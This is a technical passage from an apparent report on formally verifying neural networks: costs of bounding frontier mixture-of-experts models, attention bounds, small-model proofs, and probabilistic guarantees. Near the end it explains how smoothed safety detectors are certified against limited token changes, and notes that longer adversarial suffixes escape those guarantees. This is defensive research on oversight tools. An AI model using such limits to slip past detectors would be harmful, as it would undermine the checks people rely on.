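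In safeNLP, the contest's one benchmark about language, the proofs leave out the language model, which is the largest part of the system. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 4,000 parameters sorts these lists into two classes. One of the benchmark's two datasets concerns people asking a chatbot whether it is human. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 properties, proving 433 and refuting 647. But because X is a box of these lists, the proofs cover only the small network and guarantee nothing about a reworded sentence that the language model maps outside the box.

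### How fast the models are growing

The largest models with public weights are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The model's total number of parameters can therefore be much larger than its number of active parameters, which are the ones it uses for any one token.

One example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. According to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, about 104 billion of these are active, and the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes in a standard 16-bit format. Just storing them would fill more than 230 of the contest's 24-gigabyte GPUs.

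| Comparison | Contest network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network, total parameters | 138 million | 2.8 trillion | 20,000 | 4.3 |
| Largest network, active parameters | 138 million | 104 billion | 750 | 2.9 |
| Image transformer, total parameters | 76,000 | 2.8 trillion | 37 million | 7.6 |
| Image transformer, active parameters | 76,000 | 104 billion | 1.4 million | 6.1 |

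The fairest row depends on how a verifier handles the router. If the verifier can establish which experts the model will use for every input in X, it can ignore the others, and the active count is the right one. Otherwise it has to include every expert that the router might select.

Total parameter counts have grown unevenly. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists GShard (2020) with more than 600 billion parameters and Kimi K2 (2025) with 1.04 trillion, of which 32.6 billion are active. Kimi K3, which K3.1 Pro builds on, followed in July 2026. The total grew at most 4.7 times in the six years from GShard to K3, or roughly 29 percent a year. From K2 to K3, the total grew 2.7 times in about a year, and the active count grew 3.2 times.

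When VGG-16 joined in 2022, the contest was about 3.6 orders of magnitude behind GShard in size, and it is now 4.3 orders behind K3.1 Pro. If models kept growing at the slower rate and verifiers did not improve, the gap would widen by about one order of magnitude every nine years. At the K2-to-K3 rate, it would widen by that much in less than two and a half years. These figures cover only models whose sizes are public. Kimi acknowledged when announcing K3 that it still trailed the best proprietary models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, which may be larger or smaller.

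### Spreading a verifier over several GPUs

Developers train and run models of this size by splitting them across many GPUs. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two of the standard techniques for doing this to the verifier α,β-CROWN, using two GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculation within each layer. Each GPU holds part of the weights and part of the coefficients that CROWN carries backwards through the network, and the GPUs add up their partial results. This split halved the memory needed for the very wide network but loosened the bounds on deeper ones. Finding tight ranges for the hidden units inside a split section would have required the GPUs to exchange data at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds there. The error was almost nothing with one split section, between 2.5 and 5.6 with two, and as much as 792 with three.

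The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage. Each GPU keeps a share of every weight matrix. The GPUs assemble a layer's full matrix just before the calculation reaches that layer, then discard it. The arithmetic is the same as on one GPU, so the bounds didn't change. Peak memory fell from 14.8 gigabytes to 9.8 on a network with four layers of 8,192 units, and from 16.7 to 10.2 on one with eight layers of 4,096 units.

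A third technique, which gives each GPU its own group of layers, doesn't suit CROWN. Every backward pass runs through all the layers, so the GPUs would have to keep sending each other whole weight matrices.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a simple formula for the peak memory with sharded storage. For d layers of h units spread over P GPUs, it is about

h²(d/P + 1 + C),

where C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once. More GPUs shrink the first term but not the other two. For a deep network this is encouraging. With 100 layers, 100 GPUs and C = 4, the formula gives 6h² per GPU, compared with 104h² on a single GPU. It is only a rough guide, since it predicted savings of 12 to 21 percent for the four-layer networks and the measured savings were around 34 percent.

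During branch and bound, the weights no longer take up most of the memory. One test network, a digit classifier, has only 1.5 megabytes of weights, but when the verifier worked on 4,096 cases at a time, the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN took about 1.5 gigabytes. Splitting the weights between two GPUs slightly increased peak memory, from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes. A larger image classifier had about 95 megabytes of weights and more than 4 gigabytes of slopes, and splitting the weights didn't help there either. For one of the contest's transformers, which has only 0.3 megabytes of weights, peak memory was about 1 gigabyte.

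The slopes therefore need to be divided among GPUs as well, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin name this as the next step. It shouldn't be fundamentally difficult, because each case in branch and bound has its own slopes and a verifier can bound the cases independently. But they tested on at most two GPUs and aimed to save memory, not time. An early run seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for the sharded version, but they then noticed that the two versions were processing different workloads.

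### What one round of bounds would cost

So memory looks like an engineering problem. The arithmetic can be estimated from the compute formula in the previous section, in which a full round of CROWN runs one backward pass for every unit in the network.

The following estimate is rough and ignores several complications. It assumes a model with 100 layers, 10,000 units per token in each layer and 100 billion active parameters, reading a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The model's dimensions are round numbers close to those of K3, whose model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, a width of 7,168 and 104 billion active parameters.

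A forward pass uses each active parameter about once per token:

10¹¹ × 1,000 = 10¹⁴ multiplications.

The number of units that need bounds is

100 × 10,000 × 1,000 = 10⁹.

Each backward pass goes through half the layers on average, so a full round takes

½ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁴ = 5 × 10²² multiplications,

or about 10²³ operations, counting the addition that goes with each multiplication.

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Assuming this model trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. One round of CROWN would take less than 1 percent of that computation. A machine that performs 10¹⁴ multiplications a second would need about 16 years to finish the round, but 10,000 such machines would need about 14 hours. A frontier developer could therefore supply enough computing power for one round. The contest's limit alone rules out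 an attempt on a frontier model, because six hours on one of these machines, a generous estimate of that limit, would cover less than one part in 20,000 of the work.

The estimate counts 10,000 units per token in each layer, but an expert layer in K3 has more. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), which describes how to run the model efficiently, reports that each selected expert has 3,072 hidden units and that the experts that are always on have another 6,144 between them. With 16 selected experts, that makes 55,296 hidden units per token. Each unit combines two sums, so a verifier would need to bound about 110,000 numbers in every layer. This raises the estimate to about 10²⁴ operations, or roughly a seventeenth of the computation used in the training run. Attention would raise it further because it adds more quantities to bound.

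α-CROWN repeats the whole round each time it adjusts the slopes, so about 17 adjustments would cost as much as training the model. The cost also grows with the square of the prompt's length, because a longer prompt has more units and makes each backward pass more expensive. K3 accepts prompts of up to a million tokens, and a round at that length would take a million times as much computation as one for 1,000 tokens.

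Each round also covers only one set X. In the cat example, X was the neighbourhood of a single photograph, and the full test had 10,000 photographs. Ten thousand rounds at 10²³ operations each would take about 55 times as many operations as the training run. A developer could verify a few important properties this way, but could not do it for every prompt.

If each pair of units had its own slope, a model at this scale would need about 10¹⁸ slopes, which would fill 4 million terabytes. This follows from the count in the previous section, with 10 million units per layer once all the tokens are included. If all the units in a layer share their slopes, the number falls to about 10¹¹, or 0.4 terabytes, which is less than the weights take up. Sharing loosens the bounds, though, so the verifier can prove less.

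### Routing between experts

The router adds a difficulty that the contest's networks don't have. In K3, it scores each of the 896 experts in a layer, adds a fixed correction to each score, and picks the 16 experts with the highest totals. It then combines their outputs in proportion to their original scores. *GC-MoE K3* gives these steps for a single token, and the model repeats them for every token in every expert layer.

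This selection can make the network's output jump. If two experts are almost tied for the last of the 16 places, a tiny change to the input can swap one for the other, and their outputs may be quite different. A ReLU's output bends at zero but never jumps, so two straight lines can enclose it closely when its input range is narrow. Around a swap, any sound pair of lines must enclose both experts' outputs, however small X is.

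None of the 25 scored benchmarks in the 2025 contest is listed as using a mixture of experts. One benchmark is based on a simpler version of this design, found in some databases, where a small network chooses which of several other networks should handle a query. Verifiers did not support this switching well, so the benchmark's proposers trained a single larger network to replace the whole arrangement. That works for a benchmark, but replacing the experts in a frontier model with one dense network would give up the savings in computation that make the model practical to run.

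A sound verifier for routing is possible in principle. It could first bound every expert's score over X. An expert is certain to be selected if fewer than 16 others can outscore it, and certain to be left out if at least 16 others always do. Only the remaining experts need special treatment, much as only unstable ReLUs do. The verifier could either check each possible selection separately or compute a single bound that holds for all of them.

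How well this works depends on how many routing decisions are close. A 1,000-token prompt passing through K3's 92 expert layers involves 92,000 of them. If only one in a thousand were undecided between two experts, there would be 92 open choices and up to 2⁹² combinations, about 5 × 10²⁷. Most of these combinations might not matter, but a verifier would have to prove that.

Covering all the possible selections with one bound avoids checking each selection separately, but it requires more arithmetic and gives looser bounds. In the worst case, where the score bounds are too wide to exclude any expert, the verifier has to process all 2.8 trillion parameters and the hidden units of all 896 experts. The estimate for one round then rises from 10²⁴ operations to about 10²⁷, nearly 80 times the computation used in the training run. Whether verification is feasible can therefore depend on how tight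 the bounds are.

### Loose bounds are harder to buy off

CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds and a single backward pass, so it needs much less computation than CROWN to bound the same model. It takes about as much computation as three forward passes. A machine that would need 16 years for a full round of CROWN could run CROWN-IBP in about three seconds.

But interval bounds widen at every layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the rate depends on the absolute values of the weights, because an interval calculation never lets positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose a layer has n inputs and random weights, scaled so that signals keep roughly the same size. The average absolute value of a weight is then about 0.8/√n. Since n of these contribute to each sum, the layer makes the intervals about 0.8√n times as wide.

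For layers of 256 units, this gives a factor of about 13 per layer, or roughly 160 for two layers. In the experiment with split sections, going from four layers of 256 units to six raised the largest error from 5.6 to 792, a factor of 140. This suggests the rule is about right, though the agreement may be partly luck, since those networks were trained and their weights are not random. For layers of 10,000 units, the factor is 80 per layer, so after 100 layers the intervals would be about 10¹⁹⁰ times as wide as at the start.

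Real frontier models would not reach such numbers, because parts of them limit how large a value can become. In K3, each hidden unit in an expert multiplies a term that never exceeds 4 in size by one that never exceeds 25, so its output always lies between −100 and 100. This stops the intervals from growing without limit, but a verifier can prove almost nothing about the model's answer if it has only that range for each of tens of thousands of units per token.

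CROWN's linear bounds are much tighter, but they still lose some precision at every unstable unit. The contest's ViT networks have only two or three layers, so the results don't show how much precision would remain after 100. Even on these networks, α,β-CROWN left 75 of 200 properties undecided after 100 seconds each.

Branch and bound can tighten the bounds further, but at this scale even a large amount of compute allows few splits. After the first round, each case needs about one backward pass from the output, or 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. The compute used for the whole training run would cover about 90 billion cases, enough to try every combination of on and off for 36 of the model's billion units. Doubling the compute would add one more unit. In practice a verifier can discard many cases early and go deeper along the others, as Reluplex did when it split only about a tenth of a network's ReLUs.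 But a tenth of a billion units is 100 million, and no plausible amount of early discarding would close the gap between 36 units and 100 million.

Splitting also helps less in a model like K3. One split makes a ReLU exact, but the units in K3's experts follow smooth curves, so halving a unit's range leaves two shorter curves that still need approximating. α,β-CROWN can branch on such units, but no finite number of splits makes the bound exact.

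## What can verifiers prove about transformers so far?

Splitting into cases helps so little at frontier scale that a proof about such a model would have to rely almost entirely on the bounds themselves. This kind of verification is incomplete, meaning it can return "unknown". On transformers, it has worked for small text classifiers and single attention heads. The largest language model with a proved bound on its whole behaviour appears to have 145 million parameters, and the bound is small only for a version that predicts text much worse than an ordinary model of that size.

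### Why attention is hard to bound

In a plain ReLU network, every multiplication involves one number that depends on the input and one fixed weight. Attention multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. An attention head turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of each token it can read, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score s for each one. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

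aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The head's output is the weighted average a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ of the values. The weights add up to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the weight of every other token.

A verifier can lose a lot of precision by bounding a query and a key separately when both depend on the same input. For example, suppose that an input x, between −1 and 1, gives a query q = 2 + x and a key k = 2 − x. The score is qk = 4 − x², which always lies between 3 and 4. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of q and k, which are both 1 to 3, so it puts the score between 1 and 9, even though a score of 9 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

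CROWN's linear bounds keep track of x, but they have to replace the curved surface qk with flat planes. Over these ranges, two planes touch the surface from above:

3q + k − 3 and q + 3k − 3.

In terms of x, the two upper planes are 5 + 2x and 5 − 2x, and each reaches 7. Their average also lies above the surface and equals 5 for every x. No plane can give a tighter upper bound, because it must also cover the corners of the square where q and k are both 1 or both 3, which no value of x produces. The plane q + k − 1 lies below the surface and gives a lower bound of exactly 3.

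The loose scores then pass through the softmax. If the head reads one other token, with a fixed score of 3, the first token's weight has these ranges:

| Method | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 3 to 4 | 0.50 to 0.73 |
| Average of two planes | 3 to 5 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| One plane | 3 to 7 | 0.50 to 0.98 |
| Intervals | 1 to 9 | 0.12 to 0.998 |

Even exact ranges for the weights can lose information. Suppose both tokens have the value 10. The output is then always 10, because the weights add up to 1. But a verifier that bounds each weight separately, the first between 0.50 and 0.73 and the second between 0.27 and 0.50, can prove only that the output is between 7.7 and 12.3.

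### How hard is a single head?

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the product of query and key, rather than the softmax, makes attention hard to verify exactly. If the scores vary independently within known ranges and the values are fixed, finding the worst case takes little more than sorting. If the query and a key both vary, with each entry in its own range, the problem is NP-hard even for two tokens.

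The proof encodes the maximum cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Setting an entry of a token to the top or bottom of its range represents putting a point in one group or the other, and the highest score corresponds to the best division. Approximation is also hard in the general case. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always get within 1/200 of the output's range when the score can move by between 1.12 and 2.

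As with ReLU networks, this describes the worst case, and some useful cases are easy. If the query is fixed, each score depends on only one token. The output can exceed a level λ only if the sum of

exp(sⱼ)(vⱼ − λ)

over all the tokens can exceed zero. A verifier can maximise each term on its own, then search for the highest λ that works.

Verifiers can also handle lists of permitted words. With 20 tokens and ten candidates for each, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences, but the verifier can solve the fixed-query problem once for each of the query's ten candidates, which means computing about 2,000 scores. This shortcut applies directly only to the first layer, because in later layers each token's numbers depend on all the words.

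For the hard case, Ataei's method puts the changes to the tokens, the attention weights and their products into one optimisation problem, related to the semidefinite programs behind SDP-CROWN. This preserves the connection between where a head attends and the information it takes from there. Ataei tested the method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, using five short prompts.

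Ataei's method gave tighter bounds than CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. When every token, including the query, could change by up to 1 percent of its size, CROWN's upper bound typically exceeded the attention head's true maximum by about twice the range of possible outputs, compared with about a tenth of that range for Ataei's method.

The improvement takes far more computation. CROWN needed 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head, while the new method typically needed 22 seconds when the query could vary. The head read only five tokens in these comparisons, and with 13 tokens the median time rose to 382 seconds. The method is most accurate for changes below about 0.4 percent of a token's size. At 1 percent, 94 percent of the tests on GPT-2 fell in a range where every method had given loose bounds on artificial heads.

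Each of these results covers a single attention head and assumes a range for the tokens that reach it, so none of them bounds what GPT-2 will write.

### Sorting the softmax

A verifier that already has a range for each score can at least handle the softmax exactly. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) treats the problem as finding the lowest possible weighted average of known numbers, which are each token's contribution to the margin. Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves this average in only one direction, so the worst case has every score at the top or bottom of its range.

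With K tokens, that still leaves 2ᴷ combinations. In the worst case, the tokens that contribute least get their highest scores and the rest get their lowest, so the verifier can sort the tokens by contribution and try only each cut-off point between the two groups. For 16 tokens, that means 17 candidates instead of 65,536. In the example where both tokens have the value 10, the method gives exactly 10.

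Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that this bound is the tightest any sound method can get from the score ranges and contributions alone. It can still be too loose, because scores may move together in ways that the separate ranges don't record, and a token's value may fall whenever its score rises.

The tests of the method used small classifiers of handwritten digits, which cut each image into patches and treat each patch as a token. One classifier had 16 tokens and distinguished only 0 from 1. With a limit of 0.03 on the change to each pixel, CROWN proved robustness for 20.3 percent of the images that the classifier labelled correctly, and the new method for 77.8 percent. For a version with 49 tokens, the new method raised the share from 46.5 to 92.5 percent.

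With all ten digits, the correct digit has to score higher than nine others instead of one. At the same limit, CROWN verified 0.1 percent of the images and the new method verified 1.2 percent. Reducing the limit to 0.02 raised these figures to 3.3 and 12.9 percent.

A separate test used artificial attention problems of increasing length. The new method proved 18 percent of the properties with 4 tokens, 0.7 percent with 16, and none with 32, 64 or 128. Length may not fully explain this decline, because some of the properties may have been false. The margin left by the best attack averaged about 0.25 with 4 tokens and only 0.01 with 128, so a proof at 128 tokens would have needed very tight bounds. More tokens don't always make a proof harder, since the digit classifier with 49 tokens did better than the one with 16. These classifiers have only one attention layer, so they don't test the separate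 problem of depth.

### Why depth makes it worse

CROWN replaces each curved operation with straight lines or planes and adds up the worst-case errors. These errors occur at different inputs, so their total is larger than the error any single input can produce. Ataei proves that every method of this kind has the same weakness. Salman and colleagues proved a similar result for methods that treat ReLUs one at a time.

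In GPT-2 small, for example, layer normalisation rescales each token's 768 numbers by how spread out they are, and computing that spread involves squaring each number. If the total change to a token is limited, that change is divided among its numbers, evenly or unevenly. A method that bounds each square separately counts the full change for every number at once, which makes its bound on the quadratic part of the calculation 767 times too large.

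Ataei also studied complete GPT-2 layers, changing one token at the input and bounding the part of the effect that a straight-line approximation misses. The theory predicted that CROWN's bounds would typically be about 140 times too large. For small changes, the bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times the predicted size. Adjusting the slopes, as α-CROWN does, can't remove the main part of this error. Bounding a layer's operations jointly might, but so far Ataei has done this only within a single attention head.

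In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) could prove less about the second of GPT-2 small's twelve layers than about the first. They tried to prove that an attention head would keep attending most to the same token under small changes to the input. CROWN proved this in 43.5 percent of cases in the first layer and 0.2 percent in the second, while their own method proved it in 70.2 and 47.9 percent. Attacks failed to change which token got the most attention in 72.7 and 78.1 percent of cases, so their method was nearly exact in the first layer but missed many cases in the second.

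### Proofs about whole language models

Despite these losses, verifiers can prove some properties of complete small models. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved the planes used to bound products. If P₁ and P₂ are the two upper planes, the lower of the two at any point is

P₁ − ReLU(P₁ − P₂).

Replacing this ReLU with its lower line, αz, gives (1 − α)P₁ + αP₂, a mixture of the two planes. A program can then search for the best mixture, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs. The older method used for comparison always used P₁, which gives a highest score of 7 in the example above. The best mixture gives 5.

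They applied this to transformers with one, two, three and six layers that classify reviews as positive or negative, and to TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. Judging by the published dimensions, the six-layer model has about 9 million weights, not counting the table that turns words into lists of numbers. They tried to prove that a model's label stays the same when the numbers for one word change by less than some radius.

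The new method was little better than the old one on one-layer models, but it proved radii up to 3.6 times as large on six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. On one dataset, it took an average of 16 minutes to find the largest provable radius for a six-layer model, compared with 11 seconds for the old method. The proofs cover complete language classifiers, but all the models except TinyBERT use a simplified normalisation that skips calculating the spread, one of the operations Ataei found so hard to bound.

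Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the region around a word may contain few real words. A proof can therefore cover infinitely many lists of numbers but hardly any alternative sentences. Older work addressed this with lists of permitted substitutions. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) proved that text classifiers would keep their answers when synonyms were swapped or characters changed. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extended CROWN-style bounds to sentences in which a limited number of words can change. A linear bound is a sum with one term per word, so a program can find the most damaging set of swaps without trying every sentence. *SAFER* (2020) can handle larger pretrained models such as BERT, but it relies on randomised smoothing, which gives a probabilistic guarantee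 about a randomised version of the model.

For a general-purpose model, the natural set of inputs to verify might be every possible prompt up to some length. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. Bound propagation avoids this by using the model's weights, but it still needs a compact description of the set, and a region that encloses every token's embedding is far larger than any these verifiers have handled.

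Zhang, Huang and colleagues report the most ambitious result for a model that generates text. For each of 50 inputs, they tried to prove that GPT-2 small would still predict the same next token if the numbers representing each token changed by up to 0.002. Their method certified 45 inputs when it considered only the 20 most likely next tokens, and 20 inputs when it considered the full vocabulary.

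These certificates aren't strict proofs. The method approximates the layers by a linear function around the original input, estimates the remaining error from samples, and doubles that estimate for safety. Attacks found no counterexample to any certificate, but a rare input could still have an error larger than the doubled estimate. The researchers also give a formula for a guaranteed bound on the error, but on an artificial four-layer transformer, that bound was at least 75 times the sampled estimate.

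The certified regions are also tiny. By the researchers' calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 go only 3 to 7 percent of the way to the nearest replacement token. On that basis, no certified region would contain a sentence with even one word swapped, so the results don't cover rewording.

A different kind of bound, the Lipschitz bound, has been obtained for a slightly larger model. A function has a Lipschitz bound of K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. One simple way to get such a bound for a network is to combine the maximum amounts by which each part can amplify a change, as the crude baseline in SDP-CROWN's tests did. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited this amplification during training and produced a language model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10.

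This bound holds for the whole model and every input, so it is broader than any local robustness proof. But the model predicted the next token correctly only 21 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. When Newhouse and colleagues relaxed the limits enough to match the ordinary model's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. Under that bound, changing the input by a billionth could move the output by as much as 10²⁵⁵.

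The real model probably behaves much better. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. So the astronomical figure mostly comes from how crudely the method combines the layers. Agarwal and colleagues also suspect that a strict global limit prevents attention from switching sharply between tokens, which a model may need to do to follow exact rules.

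The largest model with a sound whole-model bound is therefore about as big as the contest's VGG-16 and about 19,000 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Proofs that a particular answer stays the same cover much smaller language models, such as Liu and colleagues' six-layer classifiers.

### What an "unknown" is worth

An "unknown" result can mean that the property is false or that the bounds are too loose, and most verifiers for transformers give no way to tell which. Attacks help by giving an upper bound on the minimum margin. In the artificial test with 128 tokens, the proved lower bound averaged −0.53 and the lowest margin found by attack averaged 0.01, so the average true minimum lies between the two. The gap of 0.54 is the most that a better verifier or a better attack could improve these averages.

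An "unknown" result would be much more useful if the verifier's error had a guaranteed limit. Suppose an attention head's output must stay below 1, and the verifier's upper bound is 1.3. If that bound can be at most 0.1 too high, the true maximum is at least 1.2, so the property is false even though nobody has found an input that breaks it. Ataei's theory provides such an error limit for a single head. When the permitted input changes are small, halving them cuts the limit to roughly a quarter, so a verifier can retry on a smaller set of inputs with a good chance of a clear answer. Nobody has an equivalent guarantee for a complete transformer.

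More computation also resolves some unknowns. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the older method failed to prove a property that the new one proved after about 800 rounds of adjustment. An incomplete verifier is therefore a sensible first step, since it can settle easy cases quickly and leave the others for a slower method.

But if a safety rule requires a proof before an AI system may act, an "unknown" has the same effect as a failure. In the ten-digit test with the limit of 0.03, such a rule would have rejected nearly 99 percent of the images that the classifier labelled correctly. An incomplete verifier may give hardly any assurance on the networks that matter most.

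### What a proof about one head could support

A proof about a single component can still test a claim about how a model works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what the parts of a trained network do, usually by studying particular inputs. A previous study identified two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that attend to an earlier copy of a repeated word. Zhang, Huang and colleagues examined both heads on 60 sentences containing a repeated name, and allowed the numbers representing each token to change by up to 0.0005.

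The method proved that one head kept the same main target in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. Because these heads are in the first layer, the proofs don't rely on sampled errors. They extend an observation about 60 inputs to a small region around each one, and they show a difference between two heads that had received the same label. At changes of 0.002, the method couldn't prove stability for either head.

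Ataei's bounds could support claims about what a head contributes to an answer. They can cover the head's direct effect on the score gap between two possible next tokens, if one scaling factor at the end of the model is held fixed. They can also cover the output of a probe, a simple detector for a particular pattern in a model's internal numbers. A developer who relies on a probe attached to one head could try to prove that no small change to the head's input will push the probe past its alarm threshold.

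Neither proof covers how later layers respond to the head's output. Combining proofs about all 144 heads wouldn't solve this, because a proof about a later head needs a guaranteed range for that head's inputs, which has to come from bounds on all the layers before it.

It can also be unclear which properties a component should have. Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained a toy transformer with 1,218 parameters to spot repeated tokens, then used their bounds to decide which of two heads to remove. The bounds showed which head had more stable attention, and the model could do without that head because the task depends on attention that changes with the input. Over 20 training runs, models pruned this way kept 84.5 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 78.5 percent for models pruned by a standard gradient-based rule.

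## What do probabilistic methods guarantee, and for how large a model?

Probabilistic methods already give guarantees about language models with 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest network in the VNN-COMP contest. Most of these methods run the model many times without bounding its hidden units, so a larger model only increases the compute needed for each run. But the guarantees allow for some failures, and their meaning depends on whether the randomness comes from a distribution of inputs, noise added to one input, or the model's random choice of tokens.

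### Inputs drawn from a distribution

The simplest method is to draw n inputs at random, run the model on each and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p = 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5 percent. A tester who sees no failures can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one test in 20 would show no failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also covers tests with some failures. It splits the permitted error between an upper and a lower limit, so at 95 percent confidence a test with no failures gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n.

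The size of the network doesn't appear in this formula, but a limit of one in a billion requires about three billion runs without a failure. For the model in the earlier compute estimate, with 100 billion active parameters, processing three billion prompts of 1,000 tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ operations. A frontier developer could run that many operations, which is about a thirtieth of the training run and about six times the 10²³ operations that one round of CROWN would take for a single set X.

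For a widely used model, even a failure rate of one in a billion may be too high. At a billion queries a day, that limit still allows an average of one failure a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a year would take about 1.1 trillion clean runs, or three years' worth of queries. In general, a clean test on n queries can't rule out an average of three failures in the next n.

Every output also has to be judged. If an automated judge raises a false alarm once in a million outputs, people have to check 3,000 false alarms in a test of three billion. If the judge always misses a certain kind of failure, the limit doesn't cover that kind.

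Conformal prediction uses similar counting to put a range around a network's outputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. The tester randomly draws 8,000 altered versions of an image and scores each one by how far the network's outputs are from a reference. The second-highest score is the threshold. With 99.7 percent confidence, at least 99.9 percent of new altered images will score below it. The confidence is less than 100 percent because the 8,000 images could be an unlucky draw.

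Using one score for the whole run matters because a network of this kind can return more than 8 million numbers for one image. If the tester set a separate limit for each number, the small chances of exceeding the limits would add up and make the combined guarantee worthless. But a single score tends to give a very wide range. Hashemi and colleagues narrow it by building a convex shape from 4,000 further sampled outputs, so that the score measures only how far a new output falls from that shape. The largest network they tested at 99.9 percent coverage had 14.8 million parameters, and verification took about six minutes on average. They also tested a network with 65.9 million parameters at 99 percent coverage, using a cruder version of the method and 921 samples.

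NNV, the contest entrant that offers conformal prediction, uses the same approach. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) set both percentages to 99.9, which takes 9,230 samples per property. They verified three properties of TinyYOLO, a small network that finds objects in images, in about two minutes each. By the same calculation, a miss rate of one in a billion would take about 9 billion samples. The computed range may leave out some possible outputs, so a property can have a counterexample even if NNV reports it as verified in this mode. The statistics would work for any architecture, but NNV doesn't yet handle attention or models that generate text token by token.

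### Noise added to the input

Randomised smoothing can protect against an attacker who chooses the input, if the attacker changes it only slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the method for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method replaces the network f with a smoothed version g, which adds random noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and averages the results. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't alter the average much, whatever f is.

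For text, the noise can hide words. Suppose a safety detector flags harmful prompts, and the noise hides each token with a probability of 0.9. If an attacker changes d tokens, the noise hides all of them in a fraction 0.9ᵈ of the copies. In those copies, the detector receives the same input as it would have without the attack, so the attack can lower the fraction of copies flagged by at most 1 − 0.9ᵈ. If the detector flagged every copy of the original prompt, and flagging half of them is enough to raise an alarm, then changing six tokens cannot prevent the alarm, because at least 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the copies would still be flagged. This guarantee depends on the detector recognising a harmful prompt with about nine-tenths of its tokens hidden.

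*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calculates the tightest guarantee that follows from the average alone by finding the worst detector that would still produce that average. To find this detector, a program sorts the noisy copies by how much rarer the attack makes them, then marks them as flagged, starting with those that become rarest, until the total matches the average. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a bag of limited capacity must be filled with the most valuable items.

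Chen and colleagues used noise that swaps tokens at random to certify a safety detector based on GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model of 2024, against an average of 2.02 token changes. They certified a detector based on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41 changes, but only within a padded region at the end of the prompt. GPT-4o's size isn't public, but the model is far larger than any that bound propagation has handled.

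These certificates cover every attack within the limit, including unknown ones. They hold with statistical confidence because the program estimates the average from samples. But they apply only to the smoothed detector's yes-or-no answer, not to what GPT-4o writes. Real attacks also often add a long suffix, which changes many more than two tokens. Chen and colleagues note that 20 added tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so at that length even a perfect detector would sometimes have to change its answer.

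### The model's own choice of tokens

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. The chance of a harmful response to a fixed prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful responses.

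Sampling can't put a useful lower limit on this chance when harm is rare. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model at a low temperature, a setting that favours likely tokens, they found no harmful responses, so the lower limit was zero. Their alternative searches the tree for harmful responses, guided by a direction in the model's internal numbers that tends to accompany them. The search computes the exact probability of each harmful response it finds, so the total is a sound lower limit on the chance of harm even if the guidance is wrong. This limit can show that a model is unsafe for a prompt, but it can't show that the model is safe.

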